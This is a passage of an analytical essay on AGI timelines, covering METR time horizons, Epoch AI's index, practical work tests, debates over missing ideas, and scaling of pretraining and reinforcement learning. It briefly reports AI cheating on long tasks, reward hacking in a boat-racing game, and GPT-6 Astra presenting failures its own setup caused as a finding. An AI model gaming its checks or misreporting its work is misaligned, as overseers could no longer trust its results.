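Since 2019, the best models' horizon has doubled every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. A later fit changed the post-2023 figure to 129 days.

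The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the error were proportionally larger for longer tasks. METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

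A tenfold rise in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This suggests that the fast growth since 2023 came partly from crossing the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in a little under a year, entirely above 30 minutes. It doubled about every hundred days, so growth had not slowed beyond the easier range.

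The 228 tasks are no longer hard enough to show the limits of the best models. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. *METR Benchmarking* also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because of cheating.

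METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new version adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement.

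### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids dependence on one set of tasks. Averaging raw scores would not work, because old models took easy tests and new models take hard ones. Epoch AI instead estimates a capability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark, all at once, so that the following formula fits the known scores as well as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

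The number *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and it differs between benchmarks. The index can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took tests in common with each. When Epoch AI introduced the index in 2025, it fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. That five-point gain is about four months' progress at the earlier rate. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put GPT-6 Astra's score at 166. A model's score can change by several points without any change in the model, because new results alter the fit for all models.

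Lee also splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering. If the two scales are comparable, GPT-6 Astra was about five months further along in mathematics than in software engineering. Abilities do tend to rise together, since otherwise a single index would fit the data badly, but the data cover only the kinds of work that have benchmarks.

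Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that 14 points a year shouldn't be treated as a speed. If one model outscores another, it is probably better, but the scores don't show how much better, since a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a very large gain in what the model can do, or almost none. In Epoch AI's formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work saved or money earned. The time horizon is better in this respect because its unit is human time, although Fithian's result shows that those hours are not all equally hard.

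### Extending the trend to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 14 times the 12-hour horizon that Claude Opus 4.6 had in February 2026. Reaching a month-long horizon would take about 3.8 doublings (log₂ 14). AI would get there in June 2027 if each doubling took 131 days, or in February 2028 if each took 196 days. If the 12-hour figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the June 2027 date would move by about five months.

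The dates are later at 80% success. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026, which is 5.7 doublings short of a month. At the same two doubling times, the horizon would reach a month in spring 2028 or spring 2029.

All four dates assume that growth stays exponential. An S-curve starts the same way and then levels off at a ceiling. If *x* is the horizon that exponential growth would give at some date, a simple S-curve with ceiling *K* gives *Kx*/(*K* + *x*). The table compares the exponential with two S-curves that have very different ceilings.

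| Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 200 hours | S-curve, ceiling 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 hours | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 91 | 166 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 182 | 1,818 |

At 12 hours the two S-curves differ by 6%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half its estimate to more than twice it, so no measurement to date could distinguish the curves. Yet on one curve AI never manages a six-week project, while on the other it manages a single project of most of a year's work at about the date forecast by the exponential. METR prefers the exponential because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in early data enormously change the ceiling of a fitted S-curve. That sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

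If progress follows an S-curve, a slowdown would become visible only late. When the time horizon reaches a quarter of its ceiling, the doubling time is only a third longer than it was at the start. For METR's post-2023 trend, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 175, just outside the current confidence interval.

Growth could also slow without reaching a ceiling. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Once this takes up a sizeable share of their computing power, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total. The essay still says the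 current rate suggests AGI in about three years.

Nobody has agreed on what time horizon would amount to AGI. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or seven months at the faster doubling time. So if the exponential trend holds, the choice of threshold has a fairly small effect on the forecast. It would matter a great deal if progress followed an S-curve with a low ceiling. Meeting a threshold on software tasks, however high, also would not show whether AI can run a hospital's finances.

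METR itself gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of someone's job. The people it timed were new to each project, so AI is being compared with a freelancer on the first day, not an employee who knows the work. The tasks come from a few technical fields. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

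### Scores compared with usable work

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software faults, shows how a benchmark can mislead. The best score reached 81% by the end of 2025, but in February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so the 81% could be too high or too low. In a batch of other benchmarks described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's reviewers passed one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for METR's trend, because METR keeps tasks private and runs them only where the provider will not retain the data.

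Even a solution that passes sound tests may be unusable. Human maintainers rejected half of the passing SWE-bench solutions they reviewed, for poor code quality or for breaking a project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to address this problem. It grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench, so this score can't be meaningfully compared with the 81% there. Still, if maintainers would reject about half of a model's changes, its work needs supervision.

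Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models, although its own setup had caused them.

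In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six models, including the two at the top of its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for work Epoch AI would accept from its staff, still out of reach even though the top index score was a record 174.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test. It uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is low for a model released well after the trend had passed half a day's work. Some of the failures probably have less to do with reasoning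 than with handling drawings and video, but an AGI would have to handle those too.

The widest gap appears in data from the AI companies themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work with those implied by METR's trend for the same models. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time only on work that would take a person about 12 minutes.

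These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam inferred the horizons on one side of the comparison from scores on Epoch AI's index, rather than using METR measurements. As he discusses, real requests also include some that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and on METR's curve, models reach that rate only on far shorter tasks. But OpenAI agrees about the direction of the gap. It reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set, as Newsroom America notes.

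### Whether usable work is catching up

People who trust the trend reply that scores on the practical tests are rising too. The best score on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold between the index's release, when it was 2.5%, and July 2026, although better software around the models accounts for part of that. In February 2026, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI, and it failed every task. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI partly automated that step and dropped it from the test, so the test's 65% average excludes a task where AI had already succeeded.

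Models' judgement has also improved, from a low base. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks that a computer can check, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and notes that this leaves out most actual jobs.

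METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels. If messy work also follows the trend but starts at a lower level, the gap is only a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 1.8 years at 131 days per doubling or 2.7 years at 196 days. Someone with a short timeline could accept that and make their predicted date two or three years later.

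Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend won't correct for the gap, and dates forecast from the trend will be too early by a growing amount. Four months of data from one company is thin evidence for this, and the sixfold rise in freelance work is evidence against it.

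So the first premise is partly true. AI systems with higher scores have also performed better at real work, but the scores greatly overstate how much of that work AI can do unaided. The evidence does not yet show whether scores and performance at real work are rising at the same rate.

A clear test would use the same practical tasks each year, keep the ones AI has mastered, and have paying clients or employers judge the results. Suppose by July 2027 the Epoch Capabilities Index has gained another 14 points and METR's horizon on checkable tasks has reached a month, but AI still completes only about 15.8% of the freelance projects acceptably and no more of Epoch AI's tasks than it does now. A fixed delay between benchmark gains and practical gains could not explain that result, because the practical scores would also have had a year to rise. The trend would then measure skill at tasks a computer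 can mark, and extending it would not give a date for AGI.

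## Whether current methods can reach AGI

Language models' test scores and practical skill could rise together for years and still level off short of AGI if the models lack something that more training won't supply. Companies first train a model to predict the next word across a large share of everything people have written (pretraining), then have it practise tasks (reinforcement learning). Some of the best-known researchers in AI think this recipe needs at least one more big idea. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that it does at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

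Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those asked, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in academia and about 20% were students.

The question covered every current approach, not only language models. It gave no date, so a researcher who expected the missing idea in 2027 and one who expected it in 2090 could both have answered "unlikely". According to The Decoder, the 24 researchers on the accompanying panel said that current systems lacked long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning, and an understanding of physical reality.

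### Five accounts of what is missing

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main thing current models lack is the ability to learn on the job, which researchers call continual learning. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building small tools out of language models, for jobs such as tidying transcripts. He rated their work five out of ten, but his bigger complaint was that they didn't improve. If he rewrote a paragraph of an essay, a model would start to make good suggestions for the next one, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned. The usual remedy is to write more detailed instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for invoices, and even odds that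 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more radical objection. He told Patel in a September 2025 interview that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He argued that it has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens there can show that it was wrong. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. His former student David Silver left Google DeepMind and in April 2026 raised over $1 billion to build such a system, trained without human examples.

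François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, rather than the skills themselves. By this definition, being able to learn a new language in a few weeks counts as intelligence, but knowing the phrases in a memorised phrasebook does not. His organisation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

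Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs a better model of how the world works than language models can form. According to Transformer, he said before leaving Meta in 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to match human intelligence. His alternative design, JEPA, compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts how that summary will change, instead of predicting every word or pixel. This could let it simulate an action before taking it. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

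Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that scaling would not bring AGI without new architectures. He thinks language models don't reason reliably about abstractions, and wants engineers to combine them with symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit rules and variables.

These proposals partly conflict. Sutton and Silver want to build in less human knowledge, while Marcus wants more explicit structure. The disagreement makes each diagnosis less credible, but if several are right, AGI needs several ideas. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also pointed out that researchers had already solved general understanding, learning from a few examples in a prompt, and reasoning. People had thought these would be enough for AGI, and they weren't. Patel expected that progress on continual learning wouldn't be enough either.

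### What the proofs of autumn 2026 settled

In October and November 2026, AI settled three famous open problems. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, probably no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. It also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size.

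These results make it hard to argue that language models only recombine what they have read. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof contains a completely new construction. Anthropic also published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and an internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. Yuan Cao, co-founder of the startup Unreasonable Labs, had earlier told Transformer that he doubted a language model could produce truly new ideas alone, comparing it to a net that always has small holes, however densely you weave it. He might answer that the programs that check such proofs are themselves symbolic, but those programs can only reject bad ideas, so the good ones have to come from somewhere else.

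In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard also suggested tests that language models were expected to fail, including producing a new theoretical insight and playing a video game that had only just come out. Models have since produced such insights and learned unfamiliar games, though the games were simple.

The proofs are weaker evidence about reliability. One false step can ruin a long proof, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis must have carried out a very long chain of abstract reasoning correctly at least once. But a system that gets a theorem right in only one attempt out of ten thousand can still prove it, as long as something rejects the failed attempts. In September, Marcus (2026) called robustness the key question in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and predicted that the model would do best where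 answers can be verified, and the proofs fit that prediction.

AI results in mathematics have almost no bearing on LeCun's objection or Patel's, because proving a theorem doesn't require handling objects or spending six months learning an employer's preferences.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet's objection had the clearest test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The games need no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

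At first, models almost completely failed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another in September.

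Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted the actions they took. In the more favourable setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had forecast and brought forward his predicted date for AGI.

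The gap between Astra's two scores is relevant to Patel's objection because the two setups differed in what the model could retain. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%, at the highest reasoning effort. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed the conversation when it grew long. There it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including no extra reasoning. So memory mattered much more than thinking time, and written notes lost a lot of useful information. This fits Patel's prediction that text summaries would be a poor substitute for experience.

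ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Chollet had warned in February that scores would rise fast if companies targeted the test, so part of the jump may come from practice on similar games.

To solve the games, Astra made up a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see a model build symbolic models of the world. He may have been right that AI needed them, but he had also argued that they would require a new architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which suggests that the notation emerged from the usual training methods. This isn't certain, because OpenAI has published little about how the system works, as Marcus complains.

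### Learning on the job and in the physical world

Astra discards its notation after each task instead of building on it in the next, as Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) points out. An employee who invented a useful shorthand would use it again in later work.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this is a difference of degree. In a reply to Patel, Greenblatt suggests that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but it is improving at both. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers the problem deeper. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

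Greenblatt's estimates imply that if a new method let AI learn as much as people do from the same amount of data, using as much computation as the brain, existing data centres could produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected companies soon to use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many, to train a single model.

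Some people with short timelines expect automated AI researchers to find such a method. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible". He argued that human researchers had sought the algorithm for most of a century, and that the automated ones would lack even a child's ability to learn. The proofs weaken his argument, because models that lack this ability have now solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

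Driving shows how large the gap in sample efficiency between people and AI can be. A teenager in Florida can take the driving test after 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. This comparison overstates the gap, because the teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving, and Waymo was already carrying passengers for many of those miles. But the gap would still be large after allowing for both.

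Patel thinks that algorithms, not hardware, limit robotics, because people can quickly learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. For now, startups collect the experience robots lack by paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. LeCun's approach has had some success, in that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before. But Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, told Transformer that general-purpose world models are roughly as advanced as language models were at the time of GPT-2, in 2019.

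AGI as defined here covers only cognitive work, so it doesn't require robots. LeCun's objection therefore matters only if office work also needs an understanding of cause and effect that language models can't acquire. The evidence on whether they can acquire it is mixed. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Others trained models to give almost flawless driving directions for New York, and found that the maps inside them contained nonsensical routes.

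### Work that nobody can mark automatically

The objection that holds up best as of 2026 is that AI has had its greatest successes in work where a program can check the answer, and most work can't be checked this way. This objection is narrower than any of the original five.

Training methods explain much of the pattern. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that this leads models to spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. 80,000 Hours explains that an attempt may run to hundreds of pages, yet the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". Because the method uses attempts so inefficiently, marking each one has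 to take few resources.

Running a shop is very different. Huxiu describes one in San Francisco that an AI managed by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, which proves little on its own because many new shops lose money. But the AI also fell behind on the rent and granted leave indiscriminately, which are errors of judgement. It would be hard to write a program that marks a decision about leave, and a manager can't repeat the same month ten thousand times and keep the best result.

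In 2025, AI models' skill at problems with checkable answers mostly did not carry over to messier ones, although AI companies had hoped it would. According to 80,000 Hours, models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at one AI company lengthened his AGI timeline because of this.

People with short timelines can answer that companies keep extending the range of work they can check. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's progress on autonomous work in early 2026 to training on those tasks, not to transfer from mathematics. A company could also write a marking scheme for legal memos and have a second model apply it, or let a project run for a week and reward the outcome. If companies can turn enough of the economy's work into practice problems, they may not need skills to transfer. Models also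 show signs of improving at work that no program can mark, such as the test designs that METR's researchers scored.

This answer has a problem when the marking is imperfect, because training then rewards whatever fools the marker. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, the AI steered in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Greenblatt thinks that models need to judge their own work accurately even while optimising against that judgement, and that they are still worse at this than people.

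There are also too many small tasks for it to be worth training a model on each one. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But it isn't worth building a training pipeline around the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a new employee can just learn them.

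Patel argues from this that the companies face a dilemma. They pay suppliers for environments where models can practise using a web browser or Excel, but that training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. The training could still make sense in the first case, because teaching a model Excel once would be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, and a company may want the revenue before models can learn on the job. Patel accepts the point about common tools, but replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

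### How long a missing idea would take

Few of these critics think AGI is many decades away. 80,000 Hours reports that Marcus and LeCun, who once did, now expect AI that could replace a human worker in about ten years. Karpathy also estimated a decade in October 2025. In early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that researchers would find another architecture as big an advance as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Altman had ridiculed Marcus's 2022 argument, and Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* presents the bet as a concession, but Altman also suggested that AI could help find the new architecture.

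In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law to estimate how long the next big advance will take. In a simple version of the rule, if the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally big idea is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of an idea that big is 25% within about five years.

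The rule is crude, and its estimate changes if more than one idea is missing. Suppose AGI needs two ideas as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once, with independent chances of success. The chance of finding both within *t* years is then the square of the chance of finding one. The median wait rises from nine years to about 22, and the chance of success within five years falls from 36% to 13%.

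Combined with Hassabis's estimate, these figures imply about a 62% chance that researchers will have every idea they need within five years. This assumes a 50% chance that no big idea is missing, a 25% chance that one is, and a 25% chance that two are. The even split between one and two is only an illustration, and researchers would still have to build AGI once they had the ideas. Even so, believing that an idea is probably missing is not enough to rule out AGI in the early 2030s.

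A new idea also needs time to mature. Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely that any new approach could go from conception to AGI within seven years. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that in 2018 today's approach was little more than a paper or two, and that seven years later its models could pass almost any written exam. Bouchard answered that those seven years had not produced AGI. Alexander expects the next idea to mature faster, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling, and companies already have the computing power. However, much of today's software suits only today's methods, so a very different approach would start with less of an advantage.

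AI may be good at searching for better learning methods, because researchers can test a new method by training a small model with it and measuring how quickly the model learns. This is only a partial test, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

### What would show that an idea is missing

A model may fail at a task because current methods are missing a necessary idea, or only because it is too small or has had too little training. Researchers can tell which by comparing successive generations of models.

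The comparison should use jobs that the models haven't trained for and that software can't grade, such as running a small shop or editing videos for one client. Each model would do the job for six months, with whatever memory its maker provides, alongside newly hired people. Employers would grade the work in the first and sixth months without knowing which of it came from AI. Patel's standard is a video editor who, after six months, understands the client's preferences and audience as well as a person would.

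Current methods are probably missing an idea if models released in 2027 and 2028 start at a higher level than today's models but improve no more than today's do over six months on the job, even as their scores on checkable work keep rising. The evidence would be stronger if companies still had to build a separate practice environment for every new kind of work, at no lower cost per skill. But if each generation learns more on the job than the one before, current methods may need only more computing power and practice.

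## Whether computing power, data and electricity can keep growing

Even if current methods need only more training to reach AGI, that training requires chips, data and electricity. The computing power that companies use to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Most short timelines depend on growth continuing near this rate for a few more years, or on better methods making up the difference.

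### What more compute buys

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its developer spends more compute on training:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *L* is the average error in predicting the next word, and *C* is the compute. *L*₀ is the part of this error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible error. Its size depends on *a*, and *α* sets how fast it falls as compute grows. If *α* is 0.05, an illustrative figure, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. Halving it would take about a million times the compute.

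A small drop in average error can reflect a large gain in ability, because most words in a text are easy to predict and the hard ones barely affect the average. Suppose predicting 2% of the words in a mathematical text requires following the argument, and a model's probability for the correct word in those places rises from 10% to 90%. The model now follows most of the argument, which it didn't before, but its average error falls by only 0.04 (0.02 × ln 9). Small gains also compound over long tasks. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% raises its chance of finishing a hundred-step task from 37% to 61%.

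In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the error of the company's models on a fixed set of code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

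The new rate may not last. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute almost at once. If so, the steep fall is mostly OpenAI catching up. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* instead stresses that researchers are getting more out of each unit of compute. Both could be true, and less than a year of data from one company isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

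### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Besides pretraining, companies use compute for reinforcement learning and for letting a finished model reason longer before it answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

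Toby Ord thinks these newer uses give poor returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he examined two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics test, a hundred times as much reasoning per question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

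Ord then compared reinforcement learning and reasoning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100, and outside estimates suggest that a similar improvement would take about 1,000 times as much reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning for the same improvement, six instead of three, so one more such step would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

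Reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training at first because companies used so little of it. A tenfold increase might raise the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once a company spends equally on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. The AI company xAI suggested that it had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Longer reasoning, by contrast, costs the company money every time someone asks a question. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributes between 63% and 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains on three tests to longer reasoning, and the rest to better reasoning at a fixed length.

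Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's evidence is thin. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes depend on a few points. In a separate study, one reinforcement-learning algorithm improved more than twice as fast as another. If the slope doubled, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) later put the fall at about 13-fold a year. Falling costs are a good answer to the worry that AI will stay expensive to use, but they help less at the frontier, because the first model to reach a new level still has to be run at the original price.

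Newer data on reinforcement learning is mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) extended two training runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit its scaling laws. The run on mathematics kept improving at about the predicted rate, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not locate a ceiling, because reaching one would have taken far more compute than its experiments used. Results for longer reasoning are more encouraging. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving with much more reasoning per task than they ever used in training.

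Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, and worried that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. OpenAI's figures are strong evidence against that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets them as showing that pretraining never plateaued. Ord's exchange rates could still be about right, but they matter less if companies can go back to pretraining, the use of compute with the best returns.

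### How large a training run could be by 2030

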